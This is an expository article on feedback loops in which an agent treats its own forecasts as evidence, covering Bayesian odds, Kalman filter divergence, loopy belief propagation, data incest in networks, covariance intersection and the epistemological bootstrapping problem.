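# Feedback loops in which an agent updates its beliefs on its own forecasts

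## Forecasts, observations and the loop between them

People, animals and many computer programs make forecasts from their beliefs and correct those beliefs when the forecasts turn out wrong. This works only if the agent distinguishes its observations from its own forecasts. Otherwise, it can mistake a forecast for an observation, revise its beliefs to match, make a stronger forecast from the revised beliefs, and repeat the cycle. The agent then becomes more certain, or drifts to a different belief, without learning anything about the world. Statisticians, philosophers, psychologists and engineers have all encountered versions of this loop.

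An agent that treats its own forecasts as evidence can grow more confident without observing anything new. For example, an agent might start by believing that rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely. Its odds of rain (the chance of rain divided by the chance of no rain) are then 60 to 40, or 1.5. If it treats this forecast as though a weather station had sent it, with a weight of 1.5 in favour of rain, it multiplies its odds by 1.5 and gets 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent. If it then takes the new forecast as evidence too, with a weight of 2.25, its odds rise to 5.06, or 84 per cent. One more round raises them to 25.6, or 96 per cent.

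Each round squares the odds, so three rounds count the original 1.5 eight times. The loop moves beliefs away from 50 per cent in either direction and leaves a belief of exactly 50 per cent unchanged. An agent that starts at 40 per cent falls to 31, 16 and then 4 per cent. Two agents that start at 60 and 40 per cent therefore end more than ninety points apart, even though the weather is the same for both.

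### World models, forecasts and evidence

A *world model* is an agent's internal representation of how things are and how they change, which it uses to make predictions. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, found no consensus among AI researchers on what such a model is or what it should predict. The team traced the idea to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a world model more plainly as a compact representation of the environment that lets an agent predict how the environment may evolve. Both a farmer's sense of how weather comes in from the west and a robot's learned simulator fit that description.

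A *forecast* is a prediction the agent makes from its own world model. An *outside observation* is information whose content depends on the world and not only on the agent's model. *Self-generated data* is anything the agent's model produces that the agent later takes in. A belief is in *drift* when the gap grows between it and what outside observation shows, or would show if the agent looked.

The rule for taking in evidence comes from probability theory. The agent's probability for a claim before it sees a piece of evidence is its *prior*; its probability afterwards is its *posterior*. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence, Bayes' rule in odds form runs:

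posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(E if H) / P(E if not H)

Suppose barometric pressure falls before 80 per cent of rainy days and before 30 per cent of dry ones. A fall in pressure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.3, about 2.67, and raises the agent's odds of rain from 1.5 to 4, or a probability of 80 per cent. Steady pressure has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.7, about 0.29, and lowers the probability to 30 per cent. Doctors calculate the same ratio when they divide a test's true positive rate by its false positive rate.

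In a sound loop, the agent compares each observation with its forecast. *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* (2026) describes an AI system built around this comparison. A program proposes changes to the code of an AI agent and keeps an explicit list of beliefs about what works. Before each change, it writes down a prediction, naming the belief at stake and the tasks that the change should affect. It then grades the prediction task by task against the raw results, ignoring the tested agent's own closing message. It leaves beliefs unchanged if the result has no bearing on them. It removes refuted beliefs from the list but keeps a record of them in a permanent history. The program consults its forecast at every step, but this does no harm because it never treats the forecast as a result.

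### Why the forecast carried no news

The rain agent multiplied correctly but used the wrong likelihood ratio. Evidence supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) lists as the weak likelihood principle. The agent computed its 60 per cent forecast from what it already believed, and those beliefs yield 60 per cent whether tomorrow is wet or dry. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds should stay at 1.5.

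It is easy to see where the figure of 1.5 came from, though, since for another listener it might be right. Imagine a neighbour who starts from even odds, reads an instrument that the agent has never seen, updates correctly and announces 60 per cent. If the neighbour's evidence is independent of the agent's own, the announcement deserves a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.5. By the same reasoning the agent's forecast may be real news to the neighbour. A good forecaster's forecasts do go together with the weather, after all. But they do so entirely through information that the forecaster already has, and no amount of processing adds to what a signal carries about its source. The agent has made a mistake about provenance: it has heard its own voice and taken it for a second witness. (An agent that has not yet worked out what its own beliefs imply is a harder case, since to such an agent the result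 of a calculation can come as a surprise.)

There is a general law that the example violates. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in an essay, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, though the mathematics is much older. The prior must equal the expected posterior, that is, the average of the posteriors the agent might end up with, each weighted by how probable the agent thinks it is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

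The equation holds because E either happens or does not. The probability of H is therefore the probability of H with E plus the probability of H without E, which are the two products on the right-hand side. In the barometer example, the agent expects a fall with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Its belief in rain will therefore end at 80 per cent with probability 0.6 and at 30 per cent with probability 0.4, which averages to its original 60 per cent. The agent cannot expect the reading to make it more convinced of rain, though it may hope to become better informed.

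When the evidence is the agent's own forecast instead of the barometer reading, the agent knows in advance that it will be 60 per cent, so P(E) is 1 and the second term vanishes. The law reduces to P(H) = P(H if E), so the agent should not change its estimate. It moves to 69 per cent anyway, which makes its expected posterior 69 per cent against a prior of 60. It breaks the law by assigning a likelihood ratio other than 1 to an input that could not have come out differently. Yudkowsky's illustration is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, where the judges took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, since witches were thought to feign virtue. Unlike the rain agent, the judges had two possible findings, and they misread one of them.

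Because the law is exact, researchers can test for violations without knowing the true answer. A rational agent's belief is a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that, as a consequence, a Bayesian's belief movement and reduction in uncertainty are equal in expectation, so a Bayesian rarely becomes very confident with little movement. The rain agent does become very confident with little movement. If movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is the probability of rain times the probability of no rain, the agent's belief moves by 0.045 over the three rounds while its uncertainty falls by 0.204, more than four times as much. A Bayesian could produce one such run by luck, but this loop produces it every time it starts from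 60 per cent.

In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) used a different test for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. A second model scored the belief expressed in each answer from 0 to 1, before and after extended reasoning, and the researchers fitted a line to see how well the first score predicted the change. For a Bayesian, the slope of that line is zero. They found widespread violations across forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions on academic papers. Models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned, and where outcomes were known, a stronger tendency to do this was associated with lower accuracy. Random error in the first score would lower the slope, so it does not explain a positive one. Overly cautious first answers might, because an agent that starts too close to 0.5 will predictably move away from it when real evidence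 arrives. The test detects updating that breaks the Bayesian rule, but a feedback loop is only one of several things that could cause it.

### Where self-generated data can enter

The rain agent treated its forecast directly as a measurement. A navigation program makes the same mistake if it loses its satellite signal and records its predicted position as a reading. But a forecast can also feed back into an agent's beliefs in less obvious ways.

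An agent may learn from samples of its own predictions. Instead of feeding back its 60 per cent forecast of rain, it imagines that tomorrow is wet or dry and updates as if that had happened. If it draws wet days six times in ten, its average belief over many such draws need not change, and the conservation law holds. But any single agent gets only one sequence of draws, which can move its belief far from where it started. An agent can therefore satisfy the conservation law without learning from the world.

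An agent may also correct an earlier forecast towards a later one. For example, on Friday it may revise Monday's forecast of Saturday's weather towards Friday's forecast, because Saturday's weather is not yet known. This is sensible if the agent has observed the sky since Monday. Without new observations, Friday's forecast contains no more information than Monday's did.

An agent can also mistake its own forecast for an observation when it rereads what it wrote. For example, it writes "rain likely" without recording that this was its own forecast, and a week later it reads the note as a report. *Source tagging*, a record of whether each item came from the world or from the agent itself, would protect against this if the agent kept the record in every copy and summary.

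Last, expectation can influence what the agent observes. An agent that expects rain looks out of the window, sees a grey haze and registers it as rain cloud. Tagging this as "observed" would be only partly right, because some of the content came from the sky and some from the agent, which cannot easily separate the two afterwards.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

All of these loops stay inside the agent. A better-known kind of feedback passes through the world. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) tells a parable about a financially sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it queue to withdraw their money, the queue convinces others, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Merton defined the pattern as a false picture of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the picture true. He added that the prophet will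 cite the outcome as proof of having been right, and called the result a "reign of error". By contrast, he noted, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. The rain agent's forecast likewise does not affect the weather.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, set out the causal steps. Someone believes that a thing has some property, acts on the belief, and by acting gives the thing that property. Biggs excludes cases where the believer only perceives the change and the thing does not actually acquire the property. He also proposed checking whether the outcome would have been different if the belief had been different. The bank would have survived if the depositors had trusted it, but tomorrow's weather would be the same if the rain agent had believed in sunshine.

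*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes the outward loop mathematically. It calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In its example, a bank judges that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The influence can also make a prediction look wrong in hindsight. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of an alarming prediction about an epidemic that prompts measures that stop the spread.

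Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the theory with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and each point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecast of 70 per cent then raises the chance to 74 per cent. If the forecaster revises to 74, the chance becomes 74.8. The process settles at 75 per cent, where forecast and frequency agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast *performatively stable*, meaning that a forecaster who retrains on the data it brings about gets the same forecast back. If the forecast has no effect on the coin, and an agent starting at 70 per cent updates on its own forecasts as the rain agent did, its forecasts rise to 84, 97 and 99.9 per cent while the coin still lands heads 70 per cent of the time.

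So the two loops respond differently to inspection. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that data gathered under a stable performative forecast cannot refute it. The forecast may still be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes self-fulfilling settings in which stability guarantees nothing about performance. To find out how such a forecast affects outcomes, someone has to change it and observe what happens. Biggs describes experimenters who did this in schools. They told teachers that certain pupils, who had actually been picked at random, had unusual promise, and compared those pupils with the rest at the end of the year.

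The loops differ in whether the forecast changes the thing forecast, which can happen even within one person. Biggs counts the placebo response as a self-fulfilling prophecy when the patient's expectation of relief brings the relief, because the pain does lessen. Merton's anxious student, who expects to fail, worries instead of studying and then fails, also changes the outcome by forecasting it. When the forecast does not change the outcome, an ordinary record of outcomes will expose the loop. If the rain agent's first forecasts of 60 per cent were sound, it will rain on about sixty of every hundred days for which the agent has raised its forecast to 96 per cent by updating on its own forecasts.

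## A forecast counted as a measurement

The Kalman filter is the standard algorithm for tracking numerical quantities, such as a ship's position or a satellite's speed. It stores an agent's best guess and the agent's confidence in that guess as two separate numbers. If the agent counts a forecast as a measurement, only its confidence is wrong at first, and the guess goes wrong later.

### One quantity, two numbers

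Take a boat somewhere along a straight canal. The filter holds an *estimate* of the boat's position and a *variance*, which is the average squared error that it expects the estimate to have. A variance of 4 means a typical error of about 2 metres, the square root of 4, which statisticians call the standard deviation. Before each measurement the filter uses its world model to forecast where the boat will be. If the model expects the boat to stay at its mooring, the forecast is simply the old estimate. Then an instrument reports a position, with an error of its own whose variance is the *measurement noise*. Write x for the forecast, P for its variance, z for the measurement and R for the measurement noise. The filter computes:

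gain K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K × (z − x)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

The filter moves its estimate from the forecast toward the measurement by a fraction of the gap between them, called the *gain*. With P and R both at 4, the gain is 1/2. A measurement 10 metres from the forecast then moves the estimate by 5 metres, and the variance falls to 2. The larger the filter's variance, the further it moves its estimate toward the measurement.

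Li (2026) shows in *State Estimation* that the update is a weighted average of the forecast and the measurement. Each is weighted by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance. The precisions add, so the new precision is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and the new variance is 2. This addition is correct only if the errors of the forecast and the measurement are independent. The filter assumes this independence and does not check it.

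### Feeding the filter its own forecast

Now suppose the instrument fails and the software gives the filter its own forecast instead of a reading. The gap z − x is zero, so the estimate does not change. The variance still falls, because its formula contains P and R but not z. Each false measurement adds 1/4 to the precision, so after n of them the variance is 4/(n + 1). It falls from 4 to 2 after one round and to 0.4 after nine, exactly as it would with real measurements.

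Then the instrument recovers and gives a position 10 metres from the forecast. The gain is now 0.4/4.4, or 1/11, so the estimate moves by about 0.9 metres. It should have moved by 5 metres, because the filter has received no new information since the variance was 4. Even if the boat stays still and the instrument keeps giving the same position, the filter needs ten real measurements to move the estimate 5 metres, when one should have been enough.

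It may not get them, because many filters discard measurements that lie implausibly far from the forecast, judged by the combined variance P + R. With P at 4, a gap of 10 metres is about 3.5 standard deviations; with P at 0.4, it is about 4.8. A filter that rejects everything beyond 4 standard deviations would accept the reading before the nine false measurements and reject it after them. In *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, Carpenter and D'Souza (2018) recommend an accurate variance because both the gain and the rejection of bad data depend on it. They also recommend that operators be able to reset the variance without changing the estimate. For the boat, resetting the variance to 4 would undo all nine false measurements, because they never changed the estimate.

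Unlike the rain agent, the filter keeps the centre of its belief in place, but its belief still changes because the variance shrinks. If the estimate puts the boat 1 metre past a bridge, the probability that the boat has passed the bridge is 69 per cent with a variance of 4 and 94 per cent with a variance of 0.4, assuming that errors follow the usual bell curve. The equality between belief movement and reduction in uncertainty fails here too. A real measurement with these numbers lowers the variance by 2 and moves the estimate by a squared distance of 2 on average, whereas a forecast counted as a measurement lowers the variance by 2 without moving the estimate.

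The collapse is even faster if the software assigns the forecast the filter's own variance instead of the instrument's fixed noise of 4. Each round then halves the variance, and nine rounds take it below 0.01. Li calls an estimate overconfident when its reported variance is smaller than the true variance of its error. As an example, Li gives one such step, fusing an estimate with a copy of itself, which halves the reported variance without changing the true error. The worst case is a variance of zero. Li observes that later data can improve even a useless estimate with infinite variance, but can never change one with zero variance, because its gain is zero.

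### How false certainty becomes error

So far the boat has stayed still, and real measurements would eventually have repaired the damage. If the boat instead drifts one metre per step while the model still expects no movement, the estimate lags behind it. With a fixed gain K and no measurement noise, each step adds 1 metre to the lag, and each update then removes a fraction K of the total. The lag after an update settles at (1 − K)/K metres. This is 1 metre with a gain of 1/2 and 10 metres with a gain of 1/11, the gain that nine false measurements produced, even though both filters receive the same readings.

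In practice this filter's gain would shrink, because every measurement lowers the variance. The gain goes from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on towards zero, and the estimate becomes a plain average of the starting position and all the measurements. A boat drifting steadily has an average position halfway along its path, so after 100 steps a filter that started in exactly the right place is 50 metres behind, yet its calculated variance is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 20 centimetres.

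All of those measurements were real. Engineers call the failure *divergence*, and Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, considered it perhaps the worst defect of Kalman filtering. In his example, one spacecraft approaches another in orbit while a radar measures the closing speed, which the filter's model assumes is constant. This is true only for an approach along the target's local horizontal. At any other angle, orbital mechanics changes the speed, and the change grows without limit. Meanwhile the gain after m measurements, P₀/(mP₀ + R), where P₀ is the starting variance, shrinks towards zero. Hagar notes that this would be desirable if the model were right, because a filter that has found a constant should stop changing its estimate.

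A filter can therefore diverge even if the agent never mistakes its forecasts for data. The forecast only has to carry more weight than its accuracy justifies, and a wrong model is enough to cause that. Counting forecasts as measurements brings the filter to the same state sooner because it lowers the gain while the instrument is off. The filter can then be almost insensitive to evidence before it has received any.

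Early work on the problem separated the variance that a filter computes from the variance of its actual errors. Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derived a rule for calculating the actual variance at each step when the model or the assumed noise is wrong, and conditions under which that variance stays bounded. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, a report from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compared the two variances for filters with faulty assumptions. For the moored boat, the actual variance after an update with any gain K, right or wrong, is (1 − K)² times the previous actual variance plus K² times R. After nine false measurements and one real one, the actual variance is 3.3, but the filter computes 0.36. A filter with the right gain would have reached 2.

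### Why engineers add process noise

The usual remedy is to admit in advance that the model is imperfect. Before each measurement the filter adds a fixed amount Q, the *process noise*, to its variance. The variance can then no longer sink to zero, because the closer it comes to zero the less each measurement can take off it, while the addition stays the same. Hagar works out where the two balance, just before a measurement:

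P = (Q + √(Q² + 4QR)) / 2

With R at 4 and Q at 2, P settles at 4 and the gain at 1/2, so the filter trails the drifting boat by only 1 metre. With Q at 0.036, the gain settles at 1/11. With no process noise, P is zero and the filter diverges as before. Hagar also describes a cruder method, which multiplies the variance by a constant slightly above 1 after each update. A factor of 2 holds the long-run gain at 1/2, and a factor of 1.1 holds it at 1/11. He shows that this method is equivalent to discounting old observations exponentially with age.

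A steady gain does not prevent divergence for every model. If the boat accelerates, a filter with any fixed gain below 1 falls further behind at every step, and Hagar concludes that process noise only delays divergence when the model's errors grow without bound. The right amount of process noise is also hard to know, because Q describes what the agent doesn't know about its own model's faults. *Adaptive and Dynamically Constrained Process Noise Estimation for Orbit Determination* (2019) gives the example of asteroid missions, where engineers know little in advance about the forces on the spacecraft and badly chosen process noise can itself make a filter diverge.

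Process noise does not stop the loop either. Suppose the boat wanders at random, so that each step adds 2 to the variance of its position, and Q is correctly set to 2. The instrument then fails for fifty steps, and the filter receives its own forecast each time. Each false measurement cancels the 2 that the filter has just added, so the filter keeps reporting a variance of 4 before each update. Meanwhile, the actual error variance grows to 104. The correct gain for the next real measurement is 0.96, but the filter uses 0.5. Process noise still helps a good deal, because a gain of 0.5 halves the error at each real reading, but it helps only once real measurements resume.

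Engineers can manage these dangers if they use real measurements and study the variances beforehand. Carpenter and D'Souza report that NASA flew well over a hundred Space Shuttle missions, and many others, with the extended Kalman filter, the version for nonlinear motion, and never attributed a failure to it.

### Messages that come back

A programmer can trace the inputs to a single filter. This is harder in a network, where each part receives summaries of other parts' estimates, and some of the information in those summaries may have come from the receiving part itself.

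In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to combine such summaries correctly. His algorithm, *belief propagation*, computes probabilities in a network of linked variables, such as diseases and their symptoms. Each node stands for one variable. It receives a message from each neighbour summarising the evidence on that neighbour's side, and it multiplies the messages together to get its belief. The multiplication is valid on a *tree*, a network without cycles, because the node divides the evidence into separate bodies that are independent given the node's state, as *An Importance Sampling Algorithm Based on Evidence Pre-propagation* (2012) explains.

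Even on a tree, a node's message must follow Pearl's rule and leave out whatever came from its recipient. Suppose nodes A and B concern the same claim, which starts at even odds. A has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and B has separate evidence with a ratio of 2, so the correct odds are 6. A sends its 3, and B multiplies it by 2 to get 6. If B replied with its whole belief, 6, A would multiply that by 3 and get 18, counting its own evidence twice. Under the rule, B replies with 2, and A also gets 6. In the equations in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (2013), the message to one parent multiplies in the messages from only the other parents.

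*Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2024) describes the rule as a correction for loops of length two, which is not enough when a network contains longer cycles. For example, variables A, B and C may form a triangle in which only A has evidence, with a ratio of 3. A sends it to B, B passes it to C, and C passes it to A. No variable has returned a message to its sender, yet A receives its own evidence as if it were new evidence from C. A second copy travels the other way round and arrives from B. If the three variables always agree, one lap raises A's odds from 3 to 27, and each further lap raises them again.

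If the links are weaker, favouring agreement by only four to one, each copy of the signal shrinks as it goes round the cycle, and the messages converge. A then ends with odds of about 5 to 1, or 83 per cent, although the correct odds are still 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Double counting on a cycle can therefore produce anything from a modest bias to confidence that grows without limit, depending on how much of the signal remains after each trip round.

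This may help to explain the mixed record of *loopy* belief propagation, as computer scientists call the practice of running Pearl's algorithm on networks with cycles anyway. *An Importance Sampling Algorithm Based on Evidence Pre-propagation* cites surprisingly accurate results, and the method has succeeded in decoding error-correcting codes. But *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes tests in which the algorithm settled on all but one network, the medical network QMR-DT, where it swung back and forth between two sets of beliefs. In several other cases it settled on beliefs that were quite inaccurate. That messages stop changing is therefore no proof that they are right. *Circular Belief Propagation for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* proposes to remove the false correlations from the messages as they travel, and reports much better results than the ordinary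 algorithm, even on networks where every node connects to every other. (Some models of hallucination in the brain also rest on messages that go round in cycles.)

### Rumours in sensor networks

Filters that exchange estimates have the same problem. Li imagines two estimators that start with the same estimate from the same source and take turns sending each other their current estimates. Each treats what it receives as independent, so it adds the other's precision to its own. The recipient's variance after successive exchanges is 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/8 and 1/13 of the original, and it continues towards zero although there is still only one piece of data. The denominators are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. After ten exchanges the variance is 1/144 of the original, whereas the single filter with its fixed noise of 4 reaches 1/11 after ten false measurements. Li compares the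 process to the way a rumour becomes "true" in society.

Researchers on sensor networks call this *data incest*. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, apply the term to online restaurant ratings. A diner leaves a poor rating. A second diner reads it and, partly because of it, leaves another poor rating. The first diner sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation and posts a third. The first diner has now counted one bad meal twice, and readers of the site see three poor ratings based on at most two meals. According to Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, this makes the estimate of the restaurant's quality both overconfident and biased.

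Hamdi and Krishnamurthy distinguish data incest from *herding*, in which people follow the public verdict so closely that their own experience stops influencing what they do. A herd can form even if each person hears every rating only once, whereas data incest requires information to return to someone who has already used it. The people involved usually cannot see the path it takes, so Hamdi and Krishnamurthy have the site's administrator remove the repetitions, which requires knowing who read what and when. Even then, exact removal is possible only if the pattern of communication meets a certain condition, and they show examples where it does not.

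As a simpler precaution, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots exchange *innovations*, the gaps between what they measured and what they had forecast, instead of their full beliefs. A full belief includes all the information the sender has ever received, so passing it on repeats old information, while an innovation comes closer to containing only what is new. This is not always enough, because two robots that use the same map will share its errors even if they never exchange beliefs.

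If the robots know exactly what information they share, they can subtract it. For two estimates with variances P₁ and P₂ that both contain the same earlier estimate with variance P₀, Li gives the correct precision as 1/P₁ + 1/P₂ − 1/P₀. When a filter receives its own forecast, all three terms are equal, so the precision correctly stays the same. However, an agent can apply this correction only if it already knows the forecast is its own.

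### Fusing estimates of unknown origin

Often nobody knows how much two estimates share. For that situation Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann devised *covariance intersection*. For one quantity it runs:

1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

x = P × (w × x₁/P₁ + (1 − w) × x₂/P₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two estimates and w is a number between 0 and 1, which the user typically chooses to make the resulting variance small. Covariance intersection gives the two precisions weights that sum to 1, whereas an ordinary filter adds them at full weight. If both estimates are copies of one source, covariance intersection therefore counts that source only once. The reported variance is never smaller than the actual one, whatever the correlation or the value of w, provided that neither input's reported variance was too small.

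The rule breaks the loop in the moored boat example. The filter's forecast and the false measurement both have a variance of 4, so the combined precision is w/4 + (1 − w)/4, which is 1/4 for every w. The variance is therefore still 4 after nine rounds. The proviso is necessary because the rule can settle on a variance of 1 without any observation if the software labels the forecast as a measurement with a noise variance of 1.

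Covariance intersection sacrifices precision. For a single quantity, it can never give a variance below the smaller of the two it receives. If the boat's instrument works and sends a hundred real readings, each with a noise variance of 4, a filter that combines everything this way ends with a variance of 4, where a Kalman filter would correctly reach 0.04. The rule does better when the estimates cover several quantities and each is strong where the other is weak. If one robot knows its target's east–west position with a variance of 1 and its north–south position with a variance of 9, and another robot has the reverse, covariance intersection gives 1.8 in both directions, much better overall than either robot alone. Treating the robots as independent would give 0.9. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) makes the same comparison for a symmetric case in two dimensions and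 stresses that the larger variance is deliberate. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) offers a rule that loses less precision while still allowing for unknown correlation.

A better compromise is possible when part of the history is recorded. Li describes *split covariance intersection*, which divides each estimate's variance into a part that may be correlated with other estimates and a part known to be independent. It applies the cautious weights only to the part that may be correlated. For example, two stations start from the same charted position for the boat, with a variance of 4, and each adds one reading of its own with a noise variance of 4. Each station's estimate then has a variance of 2. Combining the two estimates gives the following results.

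| Rule | Variance it reports | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the stations as independent | 1 | 1.5 |
| Subtract the shared position | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Covariance intersection | 2 | 1.5 |
| Split covariance intersection | 1.5 | 1.5 |

All the rules except subtraction give the same estimate here, the midpoint between the two stations, and differ only in the variance they attach to it. That variance sets the gain, so the rules weight the next reading differently.

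The split rule is a numerical form of source tagging, and it works only if the tags are correct. When the moored boat's filter receives a real reading tagged "independent", its variance correctly falls from 4 to 2. A forecast tagged "possibly correlated" leaves the variance at 4. If the software wrongly tags the forecast as independent, the variance falls to 2, as it did in the ordinary filter.

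## What an agent can and cannot learn from its own forecasts

A programmer gave the moored boat's filter its noise figures and tags. An agent without a programmer has to judge for itself how far to trust a source, and it may be tempted to judge by the source's own output. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. In the standard example, which Jonathan Vogel described in 2000, a driver named Roxanne checks her fuel gauge against its own readings.

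### The fuel gauge

Roxanne's gauge works, but she has never checked it and has no reason to think it either reliable or unreliable. As Briesen sets it out in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, she reasons in five steps:

(a) On this occasion, the gauge reads F.

(b) On this occasion, the tank is full.

(c) So on this occasion, the reading matches the contents of the tank.

(d) On many occasions, the reading has matched the contents of the tank.

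(e) So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne gets (a) by looking at the gauge and (b) by trusting it, and (c) follows from the two. She repeats this on other days, whatever the reading, until she has the record in (d), and then generalises to (e). Most philosophers agree that something has gone wrong, since she would have reached (e) with a broken gauge too. The faulty step is hard to find, especially for *reliabilists*, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no evidence against it. Roxanne's eyesight and gauge are both reliable, and so are deduction and generalising from a long record. Vogel concluded from this that reliabilism is false.

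An example with invented numbers shows where the fault lies. Suppose the tank is equally likely to be full or half full each day, because Roxanne's brother drives or refills the car overnight. (Titelbaum adds the brother in *Tell Me You Love Me* so that no pattern in the readings gives a clue to whether the gauge works.) Suppose also that the gauge is equally likely to work perfectly or to show one of the two levels at random. A reading of F is then equally probable whether or not the gauge works, so the probability that it works stays at 50 per cent, while the probability that the tank is full rises to 75 per cent. If Roxanne now treats "full" as a fact rather than as 75 per cent probable, she records a full tank and a matching reading. A working gauge produces that pair on half of all days and a random one on a quarter, so she applies a likelihood ratio of 2 and her confidence in the gauge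 rises to 67 per cent. If she does this every day, it reaches 99.9 per cent after ten days.

A dipstick reading that showed a full tank would justify the same ratio of 2. But there would also be a 25 per cent chance of the dipstick showing a half-full tank, which would prove the gauge faulty. Averaged over both results, Roxanne's confidence would stay at 50 per cent, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Instead of checking, she assumes every day that the dipstick would show a full tank.

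The error arises even if she accepts (b) only when it is much more probable than 75 per cent. Suppose she starts out 98 per cent sure that the gauge works. Each reading of F then makes a full tank 99 per cent probable, which is enough for most purposes. Ten readings should still leave her 98 per cent sure that the gauge works, but her reasoning takes her to 99.998 per cent. Each day she ignores a 1 per cent risk that the tank is not full, and that risk comes entirely from the possibility that the gauge is broken, which is what she is investigating.

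### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends well beyond reliabilism. It affects any theory that allows *basic knowledge*, his term for knowledge that someone gets from a source before knowing that the source is reliable. Such theories reject the principle, stated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, that a source can give someone knowledge only if that person knows the source is reliable. Cohen argues that these theories make it too easy to learn that a source is reliable.

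Cohen's best-known example does not require a long record. He is shopping for a red table for his son, who worries that a table that looks red may be white with red lights shining on it. Cohen answers that the table looks red, so it must be red, and so it cannot be white under red lights. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes a later version in which the son has no such worry and only wants to know how his father knows. Cohen devised that version to show that the problem arises even without a sceptic to convince.

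Suppose that of every 1,000 tables, 200 are red, 10 are white under red lights, and the rest look some other colour. Before Cohen looks at a table, the chance that it is white under red lights is 1 per cent. Of the 210 tables that look red, 10 are white, so seeing that the table looks red raises this chance to nearly 5 per cent. It also raises the probability that the table is red from 20 to 95 per cent. Cohen can therefore be fairly sure that the table is red and that it is not white under red lights, but his confidence that it is not white comes from what he already knew about furniture shops, and looking at the table slightly reduced it.

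### The No Feedback principle

Jonathan Weisberg's *No Feedback* principle (2010) bans this kind of gain. Let E stand for an agent's premises, L for the intermediate conclusions, or lemmas, that it infers from them, and C for its final conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, feedback is present when:

P(C if L) > P(C if E)

For Roxanne, E is the list of gauge readings, L is the list of fuel levels and C is the claim that the gauge is reliable. The fuel levels alone carry no information about the gauge, so the probability of C given both lists must be compared with its probability given the readings alone. Adding the levels raises it from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Under the principle, she may not use lemmas drawn from E to infer C unless E alone makes C probable enough.

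Briesen explains that this blocks the last step, from (d) to (e). Roxanne may still believe the tank is full and drive past the petrol station, but she may not use that belief as data about the gauge. This also answers one of Vogel's challenges to reliabilists, which was to explain how a chain of reliable steps could be unreliable as a whole. Generalising from a record is reliable when the record comes from checks, but Roxanne built hers by assuming the gauge was right.

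Titelbaum gives a variant that does not rely on a generalisation, so the argument cannot be blocked at that step. Suppose Roxanne knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading, together with the fuel level she infers from it, then entails that the gauge is reliable. But if both possibilities are equally likely, a reading of F leaves the chance of a full tank at 50 per cent, so Roxanne already lacks a good reason to accept the earlier step (b).

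Philosophers still disagree about how to solve the bootstrapping problem. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp argue that Weisberg's blanket ban is unwarranted and that modest restrictions would be enough. *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* (2025) traces one defect in bootstrapping to a misuse of the principle of perfect recall, which bootstrapping tacitly relies on.

### Investigations that cannot fail

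Titelbaum objects to any theory that permits what he calls a *no-lose investigation* of a claim. An investigation is no-lose if it meets three conditions:

- At the start, the agent has no justification for believing the claim.
- The agent knows in advance that the investigation will not justify it in denying the claim.
- The agent knows in advance that, if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it in believing the claim.

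In his illustration, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is true, and to invent convincing ones if it is false. The jester tells stories all evening, and they all happen to be true. If hearing them could justify the king in believing the rumour, he could get evidence for any claim by ordering someone to provide it.

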